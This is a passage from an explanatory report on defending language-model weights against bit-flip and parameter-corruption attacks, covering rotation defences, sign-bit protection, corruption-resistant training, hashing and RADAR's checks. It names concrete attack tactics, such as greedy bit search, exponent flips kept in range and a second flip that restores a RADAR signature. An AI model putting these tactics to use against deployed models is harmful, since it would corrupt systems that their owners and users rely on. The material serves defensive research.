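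INT8 models also have a weak point that floating-point models lack. Each group of weights shares a scale factor, usually a floating-point number, that sets the size of one quantisation step. A bit flip in the scale factor changes every weight in the group. There are far fewer scale factors than weights, so a range check on them would take little compute.

If each weight is stored as a single bit, +1 or −1, a bit flip can only reverse the weight's sign. But *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports that its sign-flip attack gets past this defence, as well as defences that rescale the weights or store them in a redundant code.

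### Spreading the effect of an error

The damage from a wrong weight also depends on the signal it multiplies. If a flip makes one weight wrong by 1.28 and that weight receives a signal of 40, the layer's output is wrong by 51.2. Weight reconstruction recomputes the weights before use, which can spread an error across a group. If it spread this error evenly over four weights, and the other three received signals of 1, the output would be wrong by 0.32 × 43, or about 13.8.

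*Rotated Robustness* spreads the signal instead of the error. It uses a rotation matrix, Q, whose transpose Qᵀ reverses the rotation. A layer that multiplies its input X by its weights W can then compute the same output in another way:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W, and the model rotates its signals each time it runs. In two dimensions, a rotation can turn the signals (40, 0) into (28.3, 28.3), so a weight that is wrong by 1 changes the output by 28.3 instead of 40. Spreading the signal of 40 evenly over 4,096 positions reduces it to 40/√4,096, or about 0.6, at each position. Mixing every signal this thoroughly would be slow, so the method first runs the model on sample text to find the strongest signals and mixes those most.

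The strongest signals matter because they seem to cause the worst failures. The paper examined three language models in which a single flip was catastrophic, and in each one the altered weight received one of the strongest 0.3% of signals in its layer.

The main tests covered eight INT8 language models with 125 million to about 14 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers gave each bit in four of the models a 0.03% chance of flipping and ran 1,000 trials. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100. Unprotected Qwen2.5-7B failed in 34 trials, while the rotated version never failed. The other three models failed only once or twice without protection, so their lack of failures after rotation is weaker evidence that rotation helps.

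The researchers also used progressive bit search, the greedy method described earlier, to attack each protected model with up to 100 bit flips, running a new search for each defence. The table includes FaR, which rewires vulnerable connections; RADAR, which checks small groups of weights for changes; and a general-purpose rotation that other researchers designed to make quantisation more accurate. It gives the added time for four of the models on an Nvidia H200 GPU.

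| Defence | Flips before perplexity passed 100 | Added time to read a prompt | Added time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | – | – |
| FaR | at most 46 | 149–759% | 51–221% |
| RADAR | at most 100 | 2–5% | −1 to 131% |
| General-purpose rotation | 40 to more than 100 | 14–68% | 4–15% |
| Rotated Robustness | 79 to more than 100 | 5–14% | 0.5–10% |

On the five largest models, both rotations withstood all 100 flips. The special design did better on the three smallest models and was usually faster, but most of the protection for larger models seems to come from rotation itself. The times for FaR and RADAR come from versions the researchers rebuilt for this GPU, so the original designs might run faster with more optimisation.

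Rotation probably has little effect on accuracy. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.18 without protection, and the rotated version had a perplexity of 5.20 after 30 hostile flips. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 6.13 and 6.25. After 100 flips, the rotated Qwen model correctly answered 71.5% of a sample of questions from four MMLU subjects, close to its score before the attack. The method's extra data adds less than 0.6% to the size of the protected weights.

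The paper also measures how many bits an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and the exact rotation would have to change to reproduce a known single-flip failure in the rotated weights. The count was 1,906 for the smallest model and 6,133 and 12,197 for two larger ones, compared with at most six under FaR and two under RADAR.

These numbers overstate the protection, because an attacker doesn't need to reproduce an old failure. The greedy search pushed the smallest model's perplexity above 100 with 79 flips, although this is a milder failure. A better search might need fewer flips. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, an evolutionary search found far more harmful single flips than the greedy search did, so a model that survives the greedy search could still be vulnerable to another method.

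The protection also covers only the INT8 weights of the main layers, not word embeddings, normalisation layers, scale factors or the data that describes the rotation. Normalisation layers were the most sensitive part of two of the networks Sun and colleagues tested, so an attacker who can reach those layers could bypass the defence.

### Protecting only the most dangerous bits

If flipping a few bits causes most of the damage, the defender could protect just those bits. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* proposes using the attack's ranking to find the weights whose sign bits matter most, and reports that protecting a small fraction of them makes models much more resistant to sign flips. The defence doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

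Protecting weights can also take little storage. Suppose a defender keeps two spare copies of the sign bits of 100,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, and restores any bit that disagrees with both copies. The copies take up 25 kilobytes, and a list of the weights' positions takes up about 410 kilobytes more. The model itself takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. This method protects against memory faults, but not against software that can also overwrite the copies.

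It is hard to know which bits to protect, since an adaptive attacker will skip the protected ones and try the next candidates. Random sign flips do little harm to most models, which suggests that most bits don't need protection. But Wang and colleagues' comparison showed that different searches find different dangerous bits, so a defender who relies on one search may protect the wrong ones.

Protecting sign bits also leaves the exponent bits exposed. In tests on three language models, one well-chosen exponent flip reduced accuracy to zero. A range check would catch many of these flips, so the two defences complement each other. An attacker could still look for exponent flips that keep a weight in range, such as one that changes 0.5 to 1.

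### Training against the worst nearby change

Developers can also train a model to tolerate changes. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low loss. Corruption-resistant training looks for parameters whose loss stays low under the worst change within a budget:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner problem is the budget form of the attack, so the trainer can use the same one-step and multi-step methods. For each batch of data, the simplest version works as follows:

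1. Compute the gradient at θ, and use it to find a harmful change δ.
2. Compute the gradient again at θ + δ.
3. Return to θ, and update it with the second gradient.

This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, and finding δ in several steps takes more.

Suppose training can settle in one of two valleys. At a distance δ from the bottom, the loss is 10δ² in the first valley and 0.02 + δ² in the second. Ordinary training settles in the first because its lowest loss is zero. With a budget of 0.1, the worst loss is 0.1 in the first valley and 0.03 in the second, so corruption-resistant training settles in the second. With a budget below about 0.047, it would also settle in the first.

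Sun and colleagues and Zhang, Luo and colleagues developed versions of this training in 2020 and 2021. Both groups reported that it made models more tolerant of parameter changes and also more accurate. The gain in accuracy is plausible because a model in a wide valley may depend less on the details of its training data. But both groups trained models that are small by today's standards. *Rotated Robustness* notes that retraining a large language model to tolerate parameter changes requires compute-intensive extra optimisation and may affect its normal performance.

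The benefit also depends on the budget. Training against changes of up to 0.001 per weight may not protect against a sign flip that moves one weight from 0.5 to −0.5, a change 1,000 times as large. This kind of training is therefore better suited to defending against small changes to many weights than against bit flips. Even for small changes, it does not prove that the model is robust, because the inner search may miss the worst δ.

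### Detecting a change

The defences that limit or spread an error help a model tolerate a change, but they don't necessarily reveal it. To detect a change in a model file, the owner can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from every bit of the file. With a standard 256-bit hash, even a tiny change to one weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint. Keeping weights in range or spreading the change thinly therefore doesn't help an attacker avoid detection.

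The owner has to keep the correct fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't alter, or sign it digitally. Otherwise, someone who replaces the file can replace the fingerprint too. A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the original model was sound. If malicious clients poisoned the model during federated training, the fingerprint of the finished file will still match.

A check when the model loads also misses any later change to the weights. Rowhammer changes the copy in memory and leaves the file intact, so the file would still pass the check while the running model gave wrong answers. Reloading the model removes both the change and the evidence of it. To detect such an attack, the system has to keep checking the weights in memory. If it checks every ten minutes, a flipped bit can go unnoticed for up to ten minutes.

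RADAR checks the weights each time the model uses them. To keep this fast, it uses a two-bit signature for each group of 512 weights. Two bits have only four possible values, so many changes give the same signature. This is why an adaptive attacker needed only two flips in the tests above, one to do the damage and another in the same group to restore the signature.

Protection also depends on how the system responds to a detected change. RADAR suppresses the weights in any group that fails the check, without restoring their original values. In the test with random flips, each group of 512 weights had a 71% chance of containing at least one flip, so RADAR was liable to suppress most of the model. All its trials failed, even though the unprotected models survived at least 96% of theirs. Reloading the affected weights from a verified file would avoid this problem but cause a short interruption.

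ECC can also give an early warning, because the hardware counts the errors it corrects. Lin and colleagues suggest that administrators treat a sudden rise in this count as a sign of attack. But the counter on the cards they studied becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and silent errors don't trigger the automatic replacement of faulty rows, which is the hardware's other main warning sign.
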